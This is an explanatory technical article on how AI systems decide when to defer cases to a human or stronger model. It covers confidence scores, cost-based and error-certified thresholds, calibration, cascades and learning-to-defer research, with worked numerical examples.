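# Relative and absolute uncertainty thresholds for deciding when an AI system should defer

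## What a deference rule is made of

A deference rule is the procedure an AI system uses to decide whether to act on its own answer or hand the case over. A content filter that sends borderline posts to a moderator has one, and so does a coding agent that stops to ask its user a question. Most such rules amount to "defer when unsure", but "unsure" could mean less sure than the system usually is, or less sure than the task requires given the consequences of a mistake. The two readings often select the same cases, so they are easy to confuse.

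The problem is older than language models. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) credits C. K. Chow's 1970 work with the first cost-based account of a classifier that may decline to answer. More work now runs through such rules. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes customer-service agents at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which follow escalation rules with thresholds that staff can adjust when staffing is tight. How unsure an agent must be before it escalates therefore depends partly on how busy the reviewers are, although a wrong answer harms the customer just as much on a busy day.

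Knowing when to defer is a separate skill from doing the task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested frontier agents on tasks with some of the necessary information removed. The agents passed 75–89% of the tasks when given complete information, but 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing.

### Score, threshold and helper

A deference rule has three parts. The confidence score is a number the system assigns to each case, with a higher score meaning the system is more likely to be right. (Some papers use an uncertainty score, which is the same scale reversed.) The threshold is the score below which the system defers. The helper is the person, stronger model, or default procedure that receives the deferred case.

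Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the first two parts as a formula. For a case x, a classifier h, a score g and a threshold τ, the system outputs h(x) if g(x, h) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. The formula does not include the helper, which matters for judging whether deferring improved the outcome.

A language model's score can come from several sources. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces, the confidence it states when prompted ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. The same model can have trustworthy word probabilities and untrustworthy stated confidence, or the reverse, so a threshold chosen for one kind of score means little when applied to another.

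*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents that carry out household and maze tasks in text environments, has all three parts in a simple form. It pairs a small, cheap language model with a large, expensive one. The small model proposes each action, and the system computes an uncertainty score from the probabilities that model gave to the words in the action. If the score exceeds the threshold, the large model chooses the action instead. Deferring about 15% of decisions was enough to match the success rate of using the large model throughout.

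A system with no written threshold still has an implicit one, since each time it acts it has chosen not to defer. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured these thresholds in eight language models. They gave each model decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, along with a stated accuracy for the available evidence, and estimated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. That point was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, meaning that the fitted escalation rate stayed above one-half even for evidence that was always right. Neither model size nor architecture predicted the threshold, so an operator who leaves it to the model won't know what it is until someone measures it.

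### One week of cases

A small invented example makes the remaining terms concrete. A model handles 1,000 cases a week, and in the first week its scores and results look like this:

| Confidence score | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 40 |

If the model answered everything, 130 answers would be wrong, a base error rate of 13%. If it instead defers every case scored 0.80 or below, the deferral rate, the share of cases handed over, is 40%. The literature more often reports coverage, which is one minus the deferral rate, here 60%. Of the 600 cases the model keeps, it gets 30 wrong, so the answered-case error is 5%. Papers on the subject usually call this selective risk.

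The answered-case error does not measure the extra work behind the improvement. Of the 400 cases that went to the helper, the model would have got 300 right. Those are more than a third of its 870 correct answers, and the helper had to redo all 300 to catch 100 mistakes.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so about 80% of the cases scored 0.80 should be right. The scores in the table are exactly calibrated, with 240 right out of 300 in the middle row. Ranking quality is a separate property, defined as how well the score puts right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the exact values.

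The usual measure of ranking quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the share of bets you would win if you repeatedly drew one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one had the higher score. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. If ties count as half a win, the AUROC in the example is about 0.74.

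That is a realistic figure. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, even with a well-calibrated score, reducing the error rate among answered questions from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71. The loss was still about 28% at 0.85, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

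A score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deferral. Yona and colleagues give the example of a system that assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Because every answer has the same score, no threshold can separate one from another.

The opposite failure, good ranking with poor calibration, matters more for choosing a threshold. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 87 right and 13 wrong, and scores every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.97. The scores rank the answers perfectly but are badly calibrated, because the answers scored 0.97 are never right. A rule of "defer below 0.9" defers nothing and lets through all 13 mistakes, while "defer the lowest 13%" catches them all. A threshold that reads the score as a probability of being right needs calibrated scores, but a percentile needs only the correct ordering, which is an advantage of measuring a system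 against its own scores.

Recalibrating a confidence score does little to improve how it ranks cases. Many recalibration methods change the scores but keep them in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot show that after any such change, a system that answers a given share of cases answers exactly the same ones as before. Temperature scaling, a widely used method, divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. It can reorder some cases, but in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on image classifiers, it improved calibration and left selective performance largely unchanged.

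Both kinds of rule assume that higher scores go with better answers. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) states that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the answered cases if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than everything above it. Suppose a system is right on 70 of its 100 highest-scored cases and on 80 of the 100 just below. Answering both groups gives 75% accuracy, but raising the threshold to keep only the top group lowers accuracy to 70%.

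Operators mostly have to check these properties themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested 304 combinations of model and condition, and in 66% of them the model's implied estimate of its own accuracy was too high.

### Relative to what?

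People call a threshold "relative" in two largely unrelated senses. With a self-relative threshold, the system defers when its score is low compared with its own recent scores, for instance in the bottom tenth of last month's. In the other sense, the threshold is relative to the helper, and the system defers when the helper is more likely to get the case right.

A Google DeepMind experiment illustrates the second sense. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI system and human raters judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. The AI's confidence score was the level of agreement among up to 50 of its attempts at the same sentence. Overall, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of the humans was right 80.6% of the time, so average accuracy gave no reason to defer to people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's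 confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the humans 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to the humans raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Deferring was justified because the humans were more accurate than the AI on the same sentences, not because 0.62 was low by the AI's usual standards. If the humans had been right on only 55% of those 280 sentences, deferring would have lowered accuracy, however unusual the AI's doubt was. A self-relative threshold cannot account for this difference because it contains no information about the helper.

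Helpers also make mistakes. In the experiment, the human majority was wrong on more than a quarter of the cases it received. Many analyses assume that helpers are always right. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026), for example, treats the reviewer as perfect and charges one unit per review. The running example makes the same assumption to keep the arithmetic simple, which makes deferral look better than it would with a fallible reviewer.

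### What each threshold holds constant

Suppose that in the example a mistake costs 10 units, a human review costs 1, and a correct answer costs nothing. Answering everything then costs 1,300 units a week, and reviewing everything costs 1,000. Deferring only the cases scored 0.60 also costs 1,000, with 100 for reviews and 900 for the 90 remaining mistakes. Deferring everything scored 0.80 or below costs 700, the lowest of the four totals, with 400 for reviews and 300 for mistakes. These costs imply a cutoff of 0.9, the confidence at which the expected cost of a mistake equals the cost of a review.

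An operator can fix any of several quantities, including price, error rate and workload. A certified threshold fixes the error rate in advance, using labelled test data to show that the error on answered cases should stay under a target, α. An error-tracking threshold does so during operation, by moving in response to observed mistakes. A self-relative threshold roughly fixes the workload. If the cases or the system change, the quantities that the rule does not fix will change as a result.

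| Threshold | What the operator sets | What it holds constant | What can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | Cost of a mistake and of a review | The price of a mistake | Deferral rate and answered-case error |
| Certified or error-tracking | Error target α | Answered-case error | Deferral rate |
| Self-relative | A percentile, or a margin below the recent average | Deferral rate, roughly | Answered-case error |

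Franc and colleagues studied three problems: minimise total loss when each deferral counts as a set loss, answer as many cases as possible within an error target, and make as few errors as possible while answering a required share of cases. They proved that the solution to all three is to answer when the expected loss on a case is below some cutoff and defer when it is above. Any score that ranks cases in the same order as expected loss also works, provided the cutoff is set correctly for that score. The system may have to choose at random which cases exactly on the cutoff to defer. In the example, a 30% deferral rate would mean deferring all 100 cases at 0.60 and a random 200 of the 300 at 0.80.

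Because the rule always has the same form, a threshold in use doesn't show which standard produced it. A cutoff of 0.9 might reflect how bad a wrong action would be, a target error rate or the number of cases staff can review. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, describe the standard method for setting a threshold of the last kind. For a system to answer a share c of cases, the cutoff is set at the percentile of scores on held-out data that leaves that share above it. Piatrashyn and colleagues did something similar for *ReDAct*. They ran the small model alone on 100 practice episodes and picked the uncertainty value that would have produced their target number of calls to the large model. Their calculation used neither an error rate nor a measure of how bad a wrong action would be.

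A percentile computed once and then left alone behaves like a fixed threshold. It becomes self-relative if the operator keeps recomputing it from the system's own recent scores. Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest a limited version of this, a warm-up run that adjusts the threshold until deferrals reach the intended number.

In the example's first week, all three rules send the same 400 cases to review. If a mistake is treated as 10 times as bad as a review, cases scoring below 0.9 are deferred. An error target of 5% defers the same cases, because answering even one case scored 0.80 would push the expected error over the limit. "Defer the lowest 40%" also matches, because 40% of that week's cases happened to score below 0.9. The 0.9 threshold depends on how bad a mistake is, but the 40% came from that week's mix of cases, so the rules can defer different cases when the spread of scores changes.

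## Thresholds set by the cost of errors and the ability of the helper

The 0.9 cutoff in the running example came from two prices, 10 units for a mistake and 1 unit for a review. It is an instance of Chow's rule of 1970, which follows from comparing the expected costs of answering and deferring on a single case. Let q be the probability that the model's answer is right, L the cost of a mistake and c the cost of a review. Answering has an expected cost of L(1 − q), since the model is wrong with probability 1 − q. Deferring costs c, provided that the helper is always right. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

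L(1 − q) > c, or equivalently 1 − q > c/L.

The system should defer when the probability of an error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake. In the example that ratio is 1/10, so the system defers when it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, or a confidence below 0.9. Because only the ratio matters, the operator doesn't have to price a mistake in money, only to decide how many reviews it would be worth doing to avoid one.

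Changing that number moves the cutoff and, with it, the amount of work that reaches the helper:

| Cost of a mistake (in reviews) | Cutoff | Cases deferred | Answered-case error | Total weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 100 | 10% | 370 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 400 | 5% | 700 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1,000 | none answered | 1,000 |

At 100 units per mistake, even the cases scored 0.95 are too risky to answer. Answering those 600 cases would save 600 units in reviews but lose 3,000 to mistakes, so the model defers on every case and the operator gains nothing from using it.

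The cost of a mistake is often a rough guess, but a wrong guess changes which cases go to review only if some cases score between the cutoff it gives and the correct one. In the example, any cost between 5 and 20 units sends the same 400 cases to review. An operator unsure whether the cost is 6 or 18 can use either, because the cutoffs are 0.83 and 0.94 and no case scores between them.

The formula does not depend on how the model usually performs. Suppose that in a harder week, 300 cases score 0.80 instead of 0.95, and the scores are still calibrated. The cutoff stays at 0.9, so the system also defers these 300 cases because the model is less able to answer them. Deferrals rise from 400 to 700, and the error rate on answered cases stays at 5%. This works only if the scores are true probabilities, so uncalibrated scores need correction with labelled data first.

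### Writing the threshold into the prompt

An operator could state the threshold in a language model's instructions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this in tests of language models. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, along with the scoring: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty for a wrong answer.

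The penalty has to make t the break-even point. If a wrong answer loses k points, a model that is right with probability q expects to score q − k(1 − q) by answering. Setting this to zero at q = t gives t = k(1 − t), so k = t/(1 − t). With that penalty, answering beats "I don't know" whenever q is above t and loses to it whenever q is below. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle value, but its own formula gives 3.)

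This is Chow's rule expressed as gains and losses relative to a review. In the running example, a review costs 1 unit and a wrong answer costs 10, so answering without a review gains 1 unit if the answer is right and loses 9 if it is wrong. This again gives a target of 0.9.

Kalai and colleagues wanted to change tests because most of them reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could never score worse than admitting uncertainty. They thought it impractical to match the penalty to real-world harm, which depends on the application and the user, and accepted a somewhat arbitrary threshold t as long as the instructions stated it. An operator with a single application can choose t better by basing it on how much harm mistakes do and how much effort reviews take in that application.

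Models do not always follow an instruction to defer below a stated confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and told them to answer only above a stated confidence, and otherwise to ask an all-knowing model for help. The models asked for help more often as the stated threshold rose, but they did not switch at the threshold itself. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was as likely to ask for help as to answer at a stated threshold of about 46%, although the instruction called for an answer. With the original wording, Gemma 3 27B almost never asked for help at thresholds below 80%, so the researchers chose a better prompt from 20 paraphrases.

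Smaller models' abstention rates depended on the prompt's wording but hardly on the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The 91% rate alone would have looked like compliance with a strict threshold.

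Larger models do somewhat better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of four frontier models, which by Moon's account abstained more as the target rose. At targets of 0.75 and 0.9, though, all four scored worse than a model that abstained on every question.

Training a model to follow the threshold t stated in its prompt also failed at first. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt that drew a random t for each training question, put it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. The trained model refused about equally often whatever t the prompt stated.

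He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to how the training algorithm normalizes rewards. The algorithm samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Most groups contain only one or two distinct reward values. If there are two, say for right and wrong answers, the division cancels the size of the gap between them. In a group with six right answers and two wrong ones, each wrong answer gets an adjusted score of −1.73 whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. The model therefore can learn almost nothing about the difference between confidence targets.

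He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down the rewards for high targets, because the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1 and would otherwise dominate training. The scaling multiplies every reward for a given target by the same positive number, so it doesn't change the break-even point. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, 9 points short of the highest target.

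The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, recalibrated the resulting probability with labelled answers, and compared it with t in ordinary code. The models then answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. An external cutoff guarantees that a stricter threshold never produces more answers, which no prompt does. The answers can still be poor, however. When Moon recalibrated on one set of questions and tested on a less familiar set, the external threshold at 0.75 scored worse than abstaining on everything.

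### When the helper can be wrong

Chow's rule accounts for the helper's time but not the helper's mistakes. If the helper is wrong at the same rate e on every case, the expected loss from deferring is c + Le, so the system should defer when 1 − q > c/L + e. With a helper who is right 85% of the time, the cutoff in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.75, and the model should keep the cases scored 0.80 that it previously deferred.

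Real helpers are better at some cases than others. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the best possible rule for this situation. They studied cascades, in which a cheap model handles each case first and may pass it to a more expensive one. Write p₁ for the cheap model's chance of being right on a particular case and p₂ for the helper's, and measure the cost of help, c, as a fraction of a mistake. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − p₁, and deferring has an expected cost of 1 − p₂ + c. Deferring is cheaper when

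p₂ − p₁ > c.

The system should defer when the helper's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of asking. If the helper is always right, this becomes Chow's rule. A wrong choice about whether to defer raises the expected loss by exactly the difference between the helper's advantage in accuracy and the cost of asking, so the added loss is small in close cases and large when the system defers to a much weaker helper.

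In the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, the human majority beat the AI by 10.8 percentage points on the sentences that went to people. If a review costs a tenth as much as a mistake, as in the running example, then under the rule the benefit of handing those sentences over exceeded the cost by less than one percentage point. Each majority vote took several raters, so a review could easily have cost more than a tenth as much as a mistake.

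Now give the running example a fallible helper:

| Model's confidence | Model right | Helper right | Gap | Defer at c = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 96% | 1 point | No |
| 0.80 | 80% | 93% | 13 points | Yes |
| 0.60 | 60% | 65% | 5 points | No |

The best policy defers the cases in the middle row and keeps those where the model's confidence is lowest, because the helper does only slightly better on them. It costs 1,210 units a week, compared with 1,260 for deferring every case scored 0.80 or below and 1,300 for deferring nothing. A cutoff on the model's confidence can't produce this policy, because any cutoff that defers the 0.80 cases also defers the 0.60 cases.

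### When the model's own confidence is enough

In practice, a system rarely knows p₂, the helper's chance of being right, in advance. The surest way to learn what the helper would do is to ask, and by then the operator has paid for the help. Most systems therefore use only their own confidence, and Jitkrittum and colleagues give a condition under which this does no harm. Their Lemma 4.1 concerns two rankings of the cases, one by the model's chance of being right, p₁, and the other by its advantage over the helper, p₁ − p₂. If the two rankings are the same, a threshold on the model's true chance of being right achieves the same accuracy as the best possible rule at every deferral rate.

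A helper who is equally reliable on every case, even a mediocre one, satisfies the condition, because subtracting a constant does not change the ranking. The condition can fail only when the helper's reliability varies between cases, as in the table above, where the model's chance of being right is lowest in the bottom row but its disadvantage is largest in the middle row.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which confidence misleads, all with image classifiers. In the first, the helper was a larger model that specialised in dogs. The smaller model had trained on all the categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while the larger model had trained on every dog breed in it but only 4% or 2% of the other images. A threshold on the smaller model's confidence sent the larger model many pictures of other things, which it classified poorly. A rule that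 also used the larger model's confidence sent it mainly dogs and was clearly more accurate. When the larger model had trained on everything, the two rules performed about equally.

Noisy labels cause a different kind of waste. The researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 categories, then trained both models on them. Neither model could do better than chance on those categories. The first model had low confidence there, so a confidence threshold kept sending those images to the second model, which did no better. Posts that human moderators cannot agree on would have the same effect on a content filter.

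The last situation was distribution shift, in which the cases in use differ from those in training. Both models trained on many examples of some categories and few of the rest, then faced a test with equal numbers of each. The larger model did better on the rare categories. The smaller model's confidence reflected training data in which those categories barely appeared, so it was a poor guide to when the larger model would help.

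The remedy was a small additional network that predicted, from the smaller model's output alone, how much the larger model would improve on it. This gave better accuracy than a confidence threshold in all three situations, without consulting the larger model on every case. However, when the specialist had seen 8% of the non-dog images, its strengths were harder to predict, and the additional network fitted its training cases closely but did poorly on new ones.

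### Training the model and the rule together

All the rules so far determine when to trust a model that has already been trained. Learning to defer trains the predictor and the deference rule together, so that each adapts to the other and to a particular helper. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which Madras and colleagues published in 2018. In it, one neural network predicts the answer and a second outputs the probability of deferring to the human. For each training case, the loss is the predictor's loss if the system answers, or the human's error plus a fixed penalty if it defers. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the expected total loss.

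Mozannar and Sontag simplified the design in 2020. Their system is a single classifier with one extra output, "defer", which competes with the ordinary labels. On every training case, the loss rewards the classifier for putting weight on the true label, and if the human expert got that case right, it also rewards weight on "defer". Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write it as

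−log s(true label) − [expert right] × log s(defer),

where s is the share of weight on each output and the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise.

This loss leads to a sensible rule, which is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the most likely label. This is the optimal cascade rule with the cost of help set to zero. Suppose that, for some type of case, the most likely label is correct with probability 0.55 and the expert is right with probability 0.60. The loss is lowest when each output's weight is proportional to how often it is rewarded. The reward rates of all the labels sum to 1, and the rate for "defer" is 0.60, so the most likely label gets 0.55/1.60, or 34%, and "defer" gets 0.60/1.60, or 37.5%. The system picks the output with the larger weight, so it defers.

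In joint training, once the system reliably defers some kind of case, the predictor's mistakes on it no longer add to the loss, so training stops correcting them. Madras and colleagues counted this as a benefit because training can focus on the cases the predictor keeps. But Leitão and colleagues point out that the predictor becomes useless on the cases that go to people. It can't give a fraud analyst a provisional opinion, for example, or competently handle the analysts' cases when they are unavailable.

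Training data are also a problem, because learning to defer needs a human decision on every training case. In fraud detection, people may see only about 5% of purchases, and those are the hardest ones. A system in use collects human decisions only on the cases it defers, so its own records are unsuitable for retraining it. Leitão and colleagues suggest training the predictor first and fitting the deference rule afterwards, as Jitkrittum and colleagues did with their additional network. The predictor then stays usable everywhere but is less tailored to its helper.

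### The better of two poor options

The cost of help can change the decision in the last example, where the model is right 55% of the time and the helper 60%. With the running example's costs, answering has an expected cost of 4.5 units. Deferring has an expected cost of 5 units, 1 for the review and 4 for the helper's likely mistakes. The helper's accuracy advantage of 5 percentage points is smaller than c, so the optimal cascade rule has the model answer. If a review cost only 0.2 units, the expected cost of deferring would fall to 4.2 and the helper should decide. Chow's rule assumes the helper is always right, so it would defer in both cases.

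Whoever decides, 40 to 45 of every 100 such cases come out wrong. The comparative rule correctly picks the better of the two options, but it doesn't take into account that both are poor. An absolute standard, such as requiring at least a 90% chance of being right, would let neither decide.

Such a standard makes sense only if there is something else to do, such as holding a payment until more evidence arrives. Suppose that holding costs 2 units, which is less than the expected cost of either the model's answer (4.5) or deferring to the helper (5). The model should then answer only if 10(1 − p₁) is below 2, which means it must be more than 80% likely to be right. The helper must be more than 90% likely to be right, because the review itself costs 1 unit. If holding costs 6 units, perhaps because a patient needs treatment now, then a 55% guess is the best choice available. The absolute standard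 is thus also a comparison of costs, but it includes the option of not acting, which a rule that compares only the model and the helper leaves out.

The usual check on whether deferral helps measures the difference in accuracy between the helper and the model, not how accurate either one is. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana et al., 2025) defines the effect of deferring a case as the helper's result minus the model's, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average over the deferred cases is the gain in accuracy from handing them over. The operator can compute it whenever the system also records what the model would have answered. The effect is +5 percentage points when the model is 55% accurate and the helper 60%, the same as when the model is 90% accurate and the helper 95%.

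These figures are the chances of being right on one kind of case. If they were averages over a mixed batch, good routing could achieve much higher accuracy. If the helper were right on all 45 cases in 100 that the model gets wrong, perfect routing would get every case right. If the helper were right on every case the model gets right and on 5 more, perfect routing would get 60 in 100 right.

*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) studied a pairing of about this quality. A small, fast model chose commands in the video game Doom, and a larger one could take over when the small one was unsure. On 600 test decisions, one of the small models agreed with a rule-based reference player 56% of the time, and a larger model answering immediately agreed 58% of the time. Letting the larger model reason first raised its agreement to 69%. The small model was right on 98% of decisions about fighting and on none about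 leaving the level. Its confidence reflected that difference, so it could help identify which decisions to defer. When the small model and the deferral rate were chosen on separate games, deferring the least confident decisions to the reasoning model beat deferring random ones by 13 percentage points.

Despite a 13-point gain from well-chosen deferrals, no version of the system reached the exit in 33 live games. The reference player never counted exploring as a correct choice, so the test accuracies were an imperfect guide to play, and the threshold was not the only cause of the failures.

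### Helpers whose reliability changes

A threshold that depends on the helper's ability goes out of date when that ability changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If p₂ can drop this much within a morning, a deference rule based on the average radiologist will send too many cases to tired radiologists and too few to fresh ones.

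The method adds a memory to learning to defer. A recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, takes in each new case and whether the helper was right on the last deferred case whose outcome is known. The classifier stays the same over time while the decision to defer changes. A simpler version learns a separate deferral output for each position in the working session.

The main test used photographs from ten categories, in sessions of 50. The three helpers were simulated, but their accuracy rose and fell as three real annotators' accuracy had. Ordinary learning to defer, with no information about time, reached 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% accuracy with the three helpers. The version with memory reached 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8% by deferring more cases when the helper was accurate and fewer when the helper's accuracy dropped. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar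 gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although with 200 answers per person the smallest gain could be due to chance.

Two further tests supported the same conclusion. The first used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. The system's AUROC for separating patients with and without each finding rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but the researchers deliberately exaggerated the fatigue, so this is a poor estimate of the gain in a real hospital. The second used hate speech and three invented patterns of change, and accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points.

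Nearly all of the gain came from knowing the helper's usual pattern. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback about the helper's recent results, accuracy on the photographs fell by at most 0.36 points, because the system could already infer most of what it needed from the position in the session. Feedback mattered more when the helper departed from the pattern, adding 0.58 points during an unexpected 15-point drop in one helper's accuracy.

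The system gets feedback on the helper only from the cases it defers, and no amount of training changes that. If it stops deferring because the helper is doing badly, it can't detect a recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case just to test the helper, so that the system can keep estimating the value of help during operation.

Their experiments hold the model's ability fixed while the helper's changes. In practice both could get worse together, for instance when a new kind of fraud confuses the software and the analysts alike. If the model is right 80% of the time on some type of case and the helper 95%, the 15-point gap justifies deferring when c is 0.1, and 5 of every 100 such cases end in a mistake. If both then lose 20 points, the gap is still 15, so the rule still defers the same cases, but 25 of every 100 end in a mistake.

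## Thresholds set from labelled test data

A rule that only compares the model with its helper doesn't limit how many answers are wrong. An operator who wants a limit might add a high cutoff, such as "answer only above 0.9". This works in the running example because the scores are calibrated. On a real system, a score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance of being right, so someone has to check how often answers with that score are right.

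A model's confidence can differ greatly from its actual accuracy. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets, including trivia questions, multiple-choice exams and extracting names from text. Average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while the actual error rate ranged from 3% to 80%. (For extraction tasks, "error" allows partial credit.) The models were most overconfident where they made the most mistakes. A case with average confidence would have passed a cutoff of 0.7 on every dataset, including the one with an 80% error rate.

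A threshold borrowed from another task can also be too strict. In *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) examined the confidence of a small model that could pass steps to a larger one. Its confidence was 0.93 to 0.97 on simple operations and 0.83 to 0.90 on steps that needed specific knowledge. A threshold of 0.93, the default for chat, sent all the steps in the lower range to the larger model, even though the small model's answers there were correct. For agents with notes from earlier sessions, lowering the threshold to 0.85 raised the share of steps that stayed with the small model from 14% to 100%. The scores came from only 20 turns of text-based work with no screen clicks, so they don't establish 0.85 as a general standard either.

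Part of the trouble is that the score depends on the constant chosen for its formula. Liu and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the words in the model's output, add 3 and divide by 3. An output whose words have a typical probability of 74% then scores 0.90. With 6 in place of both 3s, the same output would score 0.95.

Using a confidence percentile instead of a fixed score as the threshold can still produce very different error rates on different sets of questions. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), one Qwen model answered medical questions in both languages. Among the 20% of answers it was most confident in for each language, 9.8% were wrong in English and 35.4% in Arabic. The two sets contained different questions, so language may not be the only cause of the gap.

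### Choosing the threshold from test results

The remedy is to measure the errors and let them determine the cutoff:

1. Collect cases with known right answers that the model did not train on, and record its answer and score for each.
2. For each candidate threshold, compute the answered-case error.
3. Add a margin to each error rate, because the sample may have been a lucky one.
4. Starting from the strictest candidate, loosen the threshold until one fails the target, and keep the last one that passed.

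For the third step, Kotte's simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average can stray from the true average. If the system answers n of the labelled cases at some threshold and gets a share R of them wrong, the upper bound on its true error rate is

R + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

Here δ is the risk the operator accepts that the procedure will approve a threshold whose true error is above the target.

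In the running example, the first week supplies the labelled data, the target error rate is 10%, and δ = 0.1. Keeping only the cases scored 0.95 gives 600 answers with a 5% error rate. The margin is 4.996 percentage points, so the bound is 9.996% and the threshold just passes. Also keeping the cases scored 0.80 gives 900 answers with a 10% error rate. The margin is then 4.1 points and the bound is 14.1%, so this threshold fails. The system answers 600 cases and defers 400. Without the margin, it would have answered all 900, with roughly an even chance that the true error rate was above 10%.

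Hoeffding's margin is wide because it allows for the worst possible spread of losses. When each answer is either right or wrong, the operator can use the exact Clopper–Pearson bound instead. This bound is the true error rate at which 30 or fewer mistakes in 600 answers would happen only 10% of the time, which is about 6.3%. The same 600 answers would therefore also meet a 7% target.

They would still not pass a 5% target, and strict targets generally need a lot of data. Even if the model makes no mistakes on n answered cases, the exact bound falls below α only when (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. With δ = 0.1, this takes 22 correct answers for a 10% target, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with models that choose from a fixed list of options. At the thresholds tested, the models answered between 60 and 350 labelled cases, so certifying a 5% target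 required an observed error rate below about 2–3%. In five of six runs, the system deferred every ordinary test case and never exceeded the target error rate.

The order of the scan matters because testing many thresholds gives each bad one a chance to pass by luck. Scanning from strict to loose and stopping at the first failure removes this problem. The scan can select a threshold whose true error is above the target only if the first such threshold on the list passes, and the margin keeps the chance of that at or below δ. This argument holds only if the operator fixes the list without looking at which answers were right.

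In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) find the threshold by binary search. Their algorithm divides δ by the number of steps, so that the combined chance that a threshold passes by luck stays within δ. With 5,000 labelled images, the search takes 13 steps. They preferred an error target to Chow's costs because the costs can be hard to specify, for example when an autopilot hands control back to a driver.

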